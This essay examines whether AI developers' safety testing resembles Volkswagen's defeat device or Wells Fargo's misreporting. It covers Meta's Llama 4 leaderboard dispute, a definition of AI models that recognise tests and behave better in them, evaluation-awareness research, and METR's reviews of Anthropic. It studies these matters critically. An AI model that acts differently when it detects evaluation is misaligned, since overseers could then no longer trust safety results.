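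LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". It is hard to know whether the manipulation or the poor reception of Llama 4 upset him. If it was the reception, he was punishing staff for failing rather than for cheating, and other employees could conclude that they should hide a failure better next time. The public accounts don't show who decided to submit the experimental model, or whether Zuckerberg's targets influenced the decision.

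Meta broke a website's rules, whereas Volkswagen broke emissions law, and LMArena's votes measure what people like rather than what is safe. Meta's score was closer to Wells Fargo's cross-selling figure, which also made a product look more successful than it was. But the misleading impression from Meta's score lasted only days, because anyone could compare the released model with the one on the leaderboard.

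### Models that recognise a test

Researchers compared Volkswagen's software with AI before the Llama dispute. *AI Deception* (2023) discussed the software alongside an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to get past a safety test meant to remove the fastest breeders. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) observed that the impulse to deceive evaluators had so far come mostly from humans. For instance, some phone makers used software that boosted performance during common benchmarks.

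Ferrara turns the comparison into a definition. An AI system contains a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

1. Some feature of the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use.
2. The system behaves differently depending on that feature, and neither the system nor its operators disclose this.
3. The system does better in the test by the test's own criterion, so that average score in the test − average score in use ≥ Δ, where Δ is greater than zero.

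Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a safety test but only 80% of those from customers. If it refuses more often in the test because it detects the format of the questions, it has the equivalent of Volkswagen's defeat device. It has no such device if the gap arises only because customers word their requests in ways that are harder to identify as dangerous.

Ferrara counts Llama 4 as an engineered defeat device, treating LMArena's connection to a special version as the equivalent of detecting the test. That stretches the term, because the public model had no mechanism for detecting tests and Meta labeled the special version "Experimental". Meta acted more like a carmaker that sends a specially tuned car to the laboratory and sells a different one.

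The definition is more useful for devices that nobody deliberately built. Ferrara argues that training alone can produce them, because developers reward models for behaving well in settings that resemble tests. He cites a 2025 experiment on whether models could tell when they were being evaluated. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and some of the experiments on that question have drawn criticism because the results change with the wording of the prompt. But developers take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

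The comparison with Volkswagen only partly holds here. Somebody had to build Volkswagen's device knowingly, but a tester at an AI company could honestly report a pass that means very little. Leaders would influence whether anybody looked for such a false result, even though they hadn't caused it by pressuring their staff. An executive is in much the same position as Ruth Adler with her boiler if they welcome a good score and never ask how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

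### What METR could check at Anthropic

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's safety claims more closely than they examined Volkswagen's emissions claims before 2014. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. Misalignment here means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public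 evidence suggested.

The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check before publication.

METR had much closer access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August, Anthropic had publicly called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too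 low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it left out uncertainty that the company had recognised in private, much as Wells Fargo's board received a milder account than the bank's own files supported. The important difference is that an outsider read both of Anthropic's versions and described how they differed.

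Readers can't check all of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, and METR was free to say that material had been redacted, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

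Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has only about 35 employees, accepts free use of AI models from the companies it studies, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. Anthropic could also end the arrangement. METR's published criticism counts against the suggestion that it is captive. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. But METR cannot force Anthropic to answer a question or fine it for lying.

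The OCC missed the fake-accounts problem at Wells Fargo for years, despite its legal authority over the bank. West Virginia University's engineers had no power over Volkswagen, but they exposed its excess emissions because they could measure the exhaust themselves.

NOx per mile means the same thing in a laboratory and on a motorway, so a large difference between the two needs an explanation. AI safety has no equally clear measurement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who is involved in METR's work, wants investigators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions, which would also help outsiders judge the evaluators.

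### What the state laws add

Three American states have passed AI laws that apply whether or not a company invites oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

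These rules are weaker than an emissions limit because they let the company set much of the standard. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but a vague framework is hard to break. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company's separate framework for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on models used only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

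Wells Fargo's auditors took the steady dismissal of employees as a sign of good controls. An Illinois auditor who checks only whether an AI company completed its planned tests could likewise miss that the tests were too easy or that too little time was allowed for them. The audits would be more useful if auditors chose some tests themselves and spoke privately to the people who ran the others.

California also protects employees who assess or manage the gravest risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. A researcher who only makes models more capable may not be protected. Legal rights also tend to help only after an employee has lost their job, as happened to Wells Fargo's branch manager in Pomona.

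### Pressure to cheat and freedom to change the rules

The main argument for the comparison is that AI developers decide for themselves when a model is ready. A developer writes most of its own tests, runs them before launch and earns nothing from a model it holds back. A tester who finds a problem therefore delays revenue and may help a competitor. Outsiders usually see the results only after managers have decided, and they cannot see an internal model unless the company lets them. Few safety tests have a precise pass mark, so staff can make a result look better just by rewording it.

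Anthropic's disclosures show how long a safety failure can go unnoticed outside a company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months. The public learned of this because Anthropic published it in an August report, whereas Volkswagen's managers hid comparable bad news. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low.

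A company that can change its own limit has much less need to cheat, which is the best argument against the analogy. Volkswagen could not raise the American NOx limit, whereas Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons before its August report. Calvin also criticised the company for abandoning a unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei lists strict biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model and support for SB 53 among the decisions that cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

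Staff at AI companies have also voiced their worries in public, which Volkswagen's engineers did not do while the fraud was secret.

These arguments are strong reasons not to expect an organised fraud like Volkswagen's. They give much less reason to rule out softened warnings, shortened tests and limits that the developer changes when a model approaches them, because none of these requires anyone to falsify a number. The comparison with Wells Fargo's reports to its board is therefore stronger than the one with Volkswagen's defeat device. This could change as laws become stricter. A fixed legal limit would protect the public better than a company's promise, but it would also give staff a reason to cheat that they mostly lack now, especially if the developer still ran the test.

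### Signs that would separate the two views

Dates would provide some of the best evidence of whether commercial pressure decides launches. If companies set their safety thresholds and testing periods before they see a model's results, and then delay the models that fail, commercial pressure is not deciding the outcome. A delay that let a rival launch first would be especially convincing evidence of restraint. Repeatedly moving a threshold after a model has come close to it would suggest that commercial pressure is deciding.

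Outsiders could also repeat a developer's tests on the released model, with different wording and fewer clues that it is being tested. Small differences in both directions would be normal. If the company's own results nearly always looked safer, it would need to explain why, as Volkswagen had to after the road tests. Evaluators with access to private reports could also publish how often the public versions sounded more reassuring than the private ones.

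The treatment of testers would be harder to observe but more directly related to tone at the top. A board or outside auditor could compare, over several years, the promotions and departures of every tester who recommended delaying a launch with those of colleagues who approved one. It would need to include people whose warnings turned out to be wrong, because a company that rewards only correct warnings still teaches staff to wait until they are certain.
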